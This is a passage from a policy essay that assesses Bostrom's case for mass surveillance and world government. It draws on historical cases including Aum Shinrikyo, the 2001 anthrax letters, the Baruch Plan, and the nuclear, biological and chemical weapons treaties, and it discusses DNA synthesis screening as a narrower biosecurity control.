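The record is mixed. Coastal states control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from their shores, and fleets take the great majority of the world's marine catch inside those limits, so a lot of overfishing has happened under a single government. Canada took control of most of the cod grounds off Newfoundland in 1977. Its scientists overestimated the stock, ministers set the quotas too high, and in 1992 the government had to close the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The United States has done better, rebuilding about fifty depleted stocks since 2000.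 The two countries have also worked together, without a common government, to cut the number of sea lampreys in the Great Lakes by about 90%. Sea lampreys are an invasive parasite that had devastated the trout there. Forests don't fit the reply's pattern very well either. Brazil governs most of the Amazon alone, and deforestation there fell by more than 80% between 2004 and 2012, then nearly tripled by 2021.

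A single government has the authority to set a quota, but the fish survive only if it also counts them correctly and catches the people who cheat. The comparison still partly holds for tuna and other species that cross the high seas, which no state can protect alone. But an illicit experiment is much harder to spot than a trawler, so for synthetic biology the quality of monitoring probably matters more than the number of governments.

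### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate how intensive monitoring might become. The name refers to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. In his scenario, Bostrom has everyone wear a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously send encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station. An officer there can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

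The system would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Encryption would not protect plotters, because the cameras would see what they typed. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten vote to investigate. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags.

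Bostrom says that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. This can be checked against the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which projects world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, or $222.8 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. For 2019, when Bostrom's paper appeared, the figures are $88.5 trillion and $140.6 trillion.

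| Year and annual cost per person | World population | Total cost | Share of GDP at market rates | Share at purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, $140 | 7.7 billion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026, $140 | 8.2 billion | $1.15 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 2026, $180 ($140 adjusted for US inflation) | 8.2 billion | $1.48 trillion | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The claim holds today whether GDP is measured at market rates or at purchasing-power parity, but at market rates it holds only because inflation has raised GDP in dollars while the $140 has stayed fixed. Market rates suit the hardware, which costs much the same everywhere, and purchasing-power parity suits the wages of local staff. On any of these figures the cost is large but affordable, at well under 60% of world military spending.

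The weakest point is the $140 figure, which is a supposition about future prices, not an estimate. The cost would depend heavily on how often the software referred cases to a human. If officers spent two minutes a month reviewing each person, the world would need about 1.7 million of them. If the software requested a two-minute review of each person every day, it would need about 51 million, and at $15,000 a year each they would take up two-thirds of the budget.

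Bostrom expects the system to pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime. Writing from memory in 2013, Armstrong said in *Singleton* that surveillance had so far brought neither the repression people feared nor the reduction in crime its supporters promised, and he gave Britain's many cameras as an example. Those cameras mostly recorded footage for someone to watch later, so a tag that interprets events as they happen might well do better against burglary.

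Biology is a harder case. Bostrom says that feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can tell them apart from permitted behaviour. Two scientists handling tubes of clear liquid look the same on camera, even if one is making a vaccine and the other a weapon. The tags also monitor only people, so the authority would need another way to monitor AI systems running unattended in data centres.

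### Missed plotters and false alarms

Suppose that one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, which makes 8,200 plotters among 8.2 billion people. Suppose also that a detector flags 99% of plotters (its sensitivity) and clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). Both figures are generous for software looking for something so rare. The detector would find about 8,118 plotters and miss 82. It would also flag 0.1% of innocent people, or about 8.2 million.

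Someone the detector flags therefore has only about a one in a thousand chance of being a plotter. Bostrom mentions preemptive imprisonment as an extreme measure that states might take against anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Jailing everyone this detector flags would imprison about a thousand innocent people for every plotter, adding 8.2 million innocent people to a world prison population of about 11 million. Specificity would have to rise to 99.99% to reach Bostrom's ratio.

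A second check would greatly reduce false alarms. If investigators examined everyone flagged, using a method that was as accurate as the first and made independent errors, only about 8,200 innocent people would remain under suspicion. But they would also wrongly release 81 plotters, bringing the number missed to 163. If everyone were screened daily instead of once, with the same 0.1% error rate each day, the average innocent person would come under suspicion about every three years.

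Whether 82 missed plotters are tolerable depends on the weapon. If each destroyed a city of a million people, 82 million people would die, roughly as many as in the Second World War. That would be horrific, but it is about 1% of humanity, far below Bostrom's 15% threshold for the devastation of civilisation. Without the detector, which stops 99% of plotters, 8,200 attackers could destroy every large city on Earth and end civilisation.

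Stopping 99% of plotters would not be enough if a pathogen could kill billions after one release. If each of the 82 plotters missed had just a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^82, or about 56%. With a 10% chance each, it would be practically certain. If each had a 1% chance, reducing the overall risk to 1% would require missing only one plotter in 8,200, a sensitivity of about 99.99%. Nobody could verify such a figure in advance, because there have been too few real plots of this kind to test a detector on.

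Detection works much better if only a few people are capable of an attack. Among ten thousand capable people, the same detector would flag about ten innocent ones, and investigators could interview them all in a week. Background checks and laboratory monitoring, which Bostrom recommends as partial measures, rely on this group being small. They also require governments to know who the capable people are, and they fail once a technique is easy enough for millions of people to use.

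### Aum Shinrikyo

Police forces have missed plots far more conspicuous than a lone scientist's. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect led by Shoko Asahara, with thousands of members and its own laboratories. In 1989, the year it gained legal recognition as a religious corporation, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer working against the sect, along with his wife and baby son. Police took six years to solve the case.

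In 1993 the sect released anthrax bacteria from its building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, and local officials asked to inspect the building, but members turned them away. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the sect had used a harmless strain. The following June, it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Suspicion fell on a local man who had called for help and whose wife was injured in the attack. By the end of 1994, police had found traces of sarin's breakdown products near one of the sect's compounds, and a national newspaper reported this on New Year's Day. Police were preparing a large raid when, on 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

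Japan was rich and well policed, with one of the lowest crime rates in the world, and it had warnings for years. But police were wary of investigating a religious body, no law yet banned making sarin, and the separate prefectural forces shared information poorly. In 1996 the Japanese parliament made it easier for those forces to operate outside their own prefectures.

That reform gives some support to the case for world government, because it shows that closer coordination can repair a real weakness. The sect also had a large following in Russia and owned a sheep station in Australia, so a global police force might have pieced together more of the evidence. But the most important evidence was already in Japan, under one national government, and nobody put it together in time. A world police force would have to coordinate far more local branches. The High-tech Panopticon probably would have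 caught Aum, since hundreds of people knew about or worked on parts of its programme. That made Aum easier to detect than the small teams that worry Bostrom most.

### The anthrax letters and the problem of insiders

Tags and background checks are least reliable against people whose job is to handle dangerous material. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI's investigation, one of the largest in its history, lasted more than eight years.

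For much of that time, investigators concentrated on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". The government later paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million and cleared him. Investigators later focused on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, who had been helping the FBI with the case. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

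No court tested that conclusion, and it remains disputed. The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence linking the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found the evidence consistent with that link but said that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 Congress's auditors criticised the statistics behind the genetic tests. Some of Ivins's former colleagues doubted that he had the time or equipment to do the work unnoticed. But a panel of mostly psychiatric experts reviewed his medical records and judged that they supported the FBI's finding. The panel added that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the Army could have discovered that history.

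Either the attacker was, as the FBI concluded, a trusted government scientist with authorised access who then advised the people hunting for him, or the real attacker escaped one of the most intensive investigations ever conducted by a wealthy state. In both cases, there is little reason to think a world government would catch a similar person before the letters went out.

A world authority would need its own laboratories to identify pathogens and develop vaccines, so it would have its own insiders. The United States responded to the letters partly by expanding its biodefence research, and within a decade more than ten thousand people had approval to work with listed pathogens. It also tightened staff vetting, in which Bostrom sees two gaps. The first is that a malicious person can look for a country with laxer rules, and a world government could close this gap by imposing one standard everywhere.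 The second is that the rules concentrate on samples of dangerous organisms, while the danger increasingly lies in information and technique, and unification wouldn't change that.

Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before anyone can use the surveillance system, and the same rule would suit laboratories. Independence also helped in the anthrax case. The FBI could investigate an Army laboratory because it did not answer to the Army, and outside scientists and congressional auditors could then criticize the FBI. A world government could set up similar bodies, but it would have to give them the power to investigate its own scientists and officials, since no other state would be left to do so.

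## How have earlier attempts at international control turned out?

States have tried several times to control weapons technologies together without a world government. The most ambitious attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put atomic energy under an international authority. It never took effect, and states later settled for a weaker system of nuclear inspections. They also banned biological and chemical weapons by treaty.

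| | Baruch Plan (1946) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All dangerous atomic activity, and eventually the American bombs | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | All biological weapons | All chemical weapons |
| Inspection | An international authority runs the dangerous plants and inspects the rest | Inspectors account for nuclear material in states without the bomb | None | Inspectors visit declared sites, and members may demand a visit anywhere |
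| Enforcement | Swift punishment, with no veto | Referral to the UN Security Council | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Loss of membership rights, or referral to the UN |
| Participation | 10 of 12 members of a UN commission voted for it | About 190 states | 189 states | 193 states |
| Known violations | None, since it never began | Iraq, Libya, North Korea | The Soviet Union | Syria, and Russia according to Britain and others |

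### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study the international control of atomic energy. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, drew up a scheme for the committee. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace what became of the scheme, looking for lessons about technologies such as AI.

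The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium can supply a power station or a bomb, so an inspector who found one would have to guess what its owner intended. The consultants proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and operate every uranium mine, refinery and production plant in the world. States could still run power reactors under licence, using fuel from the Authority. A state that opened its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules whatever it said the plant was for, so an inspector would only have to establish that the plant existed.

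The plan also called for the Authority to spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the period, the plan depended more on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union than on punishment.

The design had two weaknesses. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for bombs, but other scientists almost immediately criticised this as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that later experience has not supported the idea. The consultants also left open what would happen to the bombs the United States already had. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, because some Americans wanted to destroy the bombs and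 others wanted the UN to keep them for policing.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. In a speech that Williams (2005) calls an introduction to a revolutionary plan, Baruch told the commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". By then he had altered the proposal considerably. His version would return mining and refining to private companies. It also called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and Baruch insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto that punishment.

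The public quarrel was mainly about the veto, although it mattered little, as Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all pointed out. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote without a veto wouldn't help them. But Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

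### Who would give up what first?

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. The Americans had bombs, factories and know-how, while the Soviet Union had none of these, but its territory was closed and the Americans knew very little about its uranium or its research. Baruch proposed to begin with a survey of Soviet resources and to have the United States surrender its bombs only at the end. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only its secrecy about its science and its uranium to bargain with, and that the United States was asking it to give up both secrets before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could withdraw after the survey having lost almost nothing.

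Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have had to give up its monopoly before it had any reliable way to learn whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

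Smaller steps would have helped only a little. A state can dismantle bombs a few at a time and stop if the other side cheats, but it can't take back information. If the deal later fell through, American planners would still have known where to find and target Soviet atomic sites, and Soviet engineers would still have known how to run an American plant. Whichever side disclosed its secrets first would therefore have borne a permanent loss.

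In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union had a veto there, so the abstentions were understood as a refusal.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. The deepest cause was a conflict between transparency and security. Any inspection thorough enough to assure the United States that there was no secret Soviet programme would also have exposed Soviet defences to a potential enemy, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil in any case. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an arrangement that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

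Many powerful Americans did not want the plan to succeed either. They believed the United States needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and expected its monopoly to last many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, doubted that Soviet industry could come close to matching it. Secrecy made American judgement worse. In January 1946, when the United States had about seven atomic bombs, military planners drew up a war plan that assumed 196. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

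Stalin committed himself to building a bomb soon after Hiroshima. The Soviet diplomat Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Such a late recollection isn't strong evidence on its own, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But the speed of the Soviet programme, which produced a bomb by 1949, fits his account. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would not have been enough, and that agreement would have required something like Stalin's early death, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or two equally armed powers.

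The Atomic Development Authority would have come close to being a singleton in its own field, though not a world government. The failure to create it is awkward for the argument that dangerous technologies need a singleton, because conditions in 1946 were unusually good. The world was in ruins, the weapon was new and terrifying, and the only government that had it formally offered to give it up. The great powers still could not agree, mainly because the plan required them to surrender so much.

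### The nuclear non-proliferation regime

The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. In 1957 states created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* fairly describes as "much weaker". The IAEA inspects mines and enrichment plants that others own, but has none of its own.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) get most of their authority from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members give up the right to nuclear weapons and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. They must also declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers,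 install cameras, and compare what they find with the state's records. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use.

This kind of accounting works well in a small facility but less well in a large one. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%, their margin of error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and seals to help detect diversions too small to show up in the measurements.

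The more damaging weakness was that inspectors looked only where states invited them. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared reactors throughout the 1980s, while its scientists worked on enriching uranium in undeclared buildings. The world learned how far they had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples, which can reveal a few stray particles of enriched uranium. Most states have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

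The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish one. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's samples did not match its declaration. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of UN sanctions have not reversed this. Where enforcement has involved force, individual states have carried it out. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025.

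Even so, far fewer states have nuclear weapons than many people once expected. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The treaty recognises five of these as nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and North Korea is the only member to have left and built a bomb. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and let inspectors confirm that it had.

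The treaty deserves only part of the credit. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their programmes, and promised to defend many allies who might otherwise have wanted a bomb. Sweden decided that a bomb wasn't worth having. Kennedy was also expressing a fear when he spoke of 25 nuclear states, so the gap between that figure and today's nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. But inspections probably helped governments to give up the bomb by assuring them that their neighbours had done the same. The regime did much less to disarm the states that already had weapons, which still own about 12,000 warheads.

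### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban therefore depends on purpose, so the same culture of anthrax bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons laboratory.

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its commanders saw little use for them alongside nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty may complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since the 1980s, parties to the convention have also exchanged annual declarations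 about their laboratories, but nobody checks these and many states don't submit them.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that sponsored the treaty, greatly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. At the programme's height, Biopreparat and the army and ministry laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the smallpox work went on while the Soviet Union was supporting the worldwide campaign to eradicate the disease.

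In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. That year a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reached the city and showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

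By then Western governments had learned about Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several of its sites in 1991 and left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts gave an innocent explanation for everything. Russia later agreed to wider visits, then let the arrangement lapse without opening its main military laboratories.

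From 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. They had a reasonable technical case, because a factory can make vaccines and weapons in the same fermenter and clean it between batches. But the United States also had its own secrets to protect. That September the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been secretly building and testing bomblets and production equipment for defensive purposes, and had left the work out of the country's annual declarations.

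There is some evidence that determined inspectors can find a biological programme. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. However, the inspectors needed four years and had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and no state has volunteered for similar inspections.

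The Convention's permanent office began in 2007 with three people, and members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2020 that its budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The body that oversees the chemical weapons ban has about 500 staff and more than €80 million a year.

In December 2022 members also set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, the group is due to make recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027. After its session in August 2026 it had five days of negotiation left. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments, but they remained far apart on trade because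 some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep the right to refuse dangerous exports.

President Trump seemed to offer a way round the old deadlock in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no details. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, found that the Convention still had no independent inspection body in November 2026, more than a year later. Software might well pick out suspicious patterns in scientific papers, satellite images and trade records, as the inspectors in Iraq did by hand. But someone would then have to visit the laboratory, and members have never agreed to allow that.

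The lack of inspectors also hurts states that comply, because they cannot clear themselves when accused. In 2022 Russia took a complaint about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council, where only China supported its call for an investigation. In April 2026 the Russian official Dmitri Medvedev accused the United States and its allies of running more than 300 suspect laboratories worldwide. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he offered no documented proof, but there is no agreed procedure for showing that he is wrong.

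### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how much difference inspectors can make. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply. The convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The Convention sorts these chemicals into three lists. The strictest covers substances such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and a state may keep no more than one tonne of them in total for research and protection. The second covers chemicals such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. The loosest covers chemicals such as phosgene, a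 poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use in huge quantities to make plastics. Inspectors concentrate on the more dangerous sites. They visit around 240 of roughly 5,000 industrial plants a year, so they reach the average plant about once every twenty years.

The treaty's greatest success has been disarmament. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors watched them destroy all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Russia and the United States had owned nearly all of these weapons, so negotiators could set matching targets for destroying 1%, 20%, 45% and finally 100% of their stockpiles. If either had stopped halfway, the other could have stopped too. This avoided the difficulty that Baruch and Gromyko had faced over who should disarm first.

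Members must also make chemical weapons a crime under their own laws, which extends the ban from governments to individuals. Japan passed such a law within weeks of Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway.

The Convention provides challenge inspections for sites that a state has not declared. Any member can demand one at short notice at any facility in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats these inspections as a precedent for inspecting AI projects, but notes that no state has ever used the provision.

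The right to demand a challenge inspection is limited. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider it frivolous or abusive. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment, and it can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. With the 12 hours' notice before their arrival, a guilty state has up to five days to clean up. Nerve agents leave lasting traces, so five days might not be enough, but an accuser who found nothing would be embarrassed and might have revealed its intelligence sources. It could also expect a demand to inspect its own laboratories. These risks probably explain why accusers have preferred other methods. The threat of a challenge may still deter some governments, though nobody can tell how many.

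### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people (more than 1,400 by the American government's count). President Bashar al-Assad joined because the United States was threatening air strikes, not because an inspector had caught him. Russia, his ally, helped negotiate the alternative. Within a year, despite a civil war, Syria had given up its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes.

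Syria's declaration was false. According to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100. If so, Assad's government declared about a fifth of the locations. Its forces kept using sarin and dropped barrels of chlorine on towns. The Convention bans chlorine as a weapon but cannot restrict it as it restricts sarin, because every country needs chlorine to clean its water.

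Investigators established what had happened, but the world's response was weak. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a UN-OPCW inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. OPCW members voted the next year to let the organisation name culprits itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such penalty for any member. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes the suspension as "largely symbolic". The United States bombed Syrian military sites in 2017, and did so again in 2018 with Britain and France. Chemical attacks became rarer, although by then Assad was also winning the war.

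Inspectors gained real access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, a change that no treaty could have scheduled. The new government opened undeclared sites, where the OPCW reported finding dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. Syria then destroyed 42 aerial bombs, its first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Writing for the Syrian state news agency, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, had praised Syria's cooperation that November.

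Russia may be a more serious case, because it is powerful enough to resist pressure. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent that Russia had never declared. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* (October 2026) blames Russia for that attack and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with Novichok in 2020. Britain also considers it highly likely that Russia poisoned Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a lethal toxin, and accuses it of systematically using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies breaking the treaty. The OPCW's laboratories independently identified Novichok-type nerve agents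 in 2018 and 2020, but laboratory tests can't show who ordered the poisonings.

Britain has responded with sanctions rather than a challenge inspection. In July 2026 it sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). An assassination needs only a small amount of poison, which routine inspections for stockpiles and factories are unlikely to find.

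### Which technologies were easier to control?

Control worked best where a weapon required something scarce, bulky and hard to disguise. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large, distinctive plants. Chemical weapons are easier to make, but a militarily useful stockpile weighs many tonnes, and some of the ingredients have few other uses. A government cheating on a biological weapons ban needs neither a large stockpile nor ingredients with few other uses. It can destroy its stock of bacteria in front of inspectors, keep a single vial, and regrow the rest in days.

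Syria allows a comparison of sarin and chlorine under the same treaty, inspectors and government. The OPCW could remove sarin and its ingredients wherever it knew of them, but it could not remove chlorine because the country needs it to treat water. Syria also hid some of its sarin programme, so a distinctive ingredient makes a weapon easier to control only if inspectors can reach the places where that ingredient might be.

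It is unclear how much of the Biological Weapons Convention's failure is due to the difficulty of inspecting biological technology. Nobody has tried inspecting it under the treaty, and states that refused inspectors had political reasons as well as technical ones. A modest inspectorate might have investigated Sverdlovsk in weeks instead of years, but it might also have missed Biopreparat, whose staff had prepared cover stories for inspectors.

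By these standards, synthetic biology is the harder of the two newer technologies to control, although companies that sell DNA provide a checkpoint that the Soviet programme never had to pass. The chips used to train frontier AI are closer to enriched uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes challenge inspections, among other methods, for finding undeclared chips. But AI research is less visible than AI training, and Scher expects it to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips and nothing else with a notable physical footprint.

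### Was a singleton needed?

The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties show that separate states can exert at least some control over a dangerous technology. The treaties have kept the number of nuclear states below ten and led to the destruction of nearly all the world's known chemical weapons. In both cases, the strongest military powers wanted the rules and were willing to put pressure on other states. That condition is hard to meet, but it requires much less than a world government.

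But the same treaties also failed in ways that would be unacceptable with a deadlier weapon. The world survived North Korea's bomb and Syria's hidden sarin. If Syria had hidden a pathogen able to kill billions after one release, finding it after the government fell would have been too late. The case for a singleton is therefore strongest for weapons that are far deadlier than sarin and as easy to hide as bacteria. The treaties also provide little evidence about controlling small groups, because their inspectors looked for state programmes.

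Most of the serious cheats were governments acting on their own territory, and a world government would take away their right to keep inspectors out. But it could also cheat as the Soviet government did when it created Biopreparat and kept it secret. Pasechnik could expose Biopreparat because Britain was willing to take him in and hear what he knew. A scientist who wanted to expose a world government's secret programme would have no foreign country to flee to.

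## Can biotechnology be controlled through DNA suppliers, laboratories and scientific restraint?

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would monitor everyone to catch the few people who might make a weapon. He also suggests a much narrower measure for biology: governments could have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. He presents this, along with background checks for laboratory staff and licences for amateur biologists, as partial protection against a limited set of dangers. If it worked well, the case for a singleton would have to be based mainly on AI and on technologies not yet invented.

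Biotechnology may be hard to control in these ways, mainly because an attacker might need very little. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief whose contributors included Bostrom, argues that this will make synthetic biology much harder to control than nuclear weapons. The brief proposed measures including better monitoring for new pathogens and UN guidance on transparency between governments, but it did not call for a world government.

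### How suppliers check orders

A company that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also establishes who the buyer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. If the software finds a match, the company investigates before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA.

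The sequence check and the customer check depend on each other. Vaccine developers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so a supplier can't judge a match without asking what the customer wants the DNA for. But an order still reveals far more about a buyer's intentions than the Panopticon's cameras could.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a comparison of more than 200 points at which governments or companies could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Synthetic DNA looked the most promising, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports DNA screening, wrote the guide, so they were already committed to the approach they recommend.

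Sequence checks cost little. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free tools that any supplier can use. Customer checks cost more because someone has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, with no loss of accuracy. Checking 10,000 customers once would cost a company about $140,000 without AI or $12,000 with it.

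### Who screens already?

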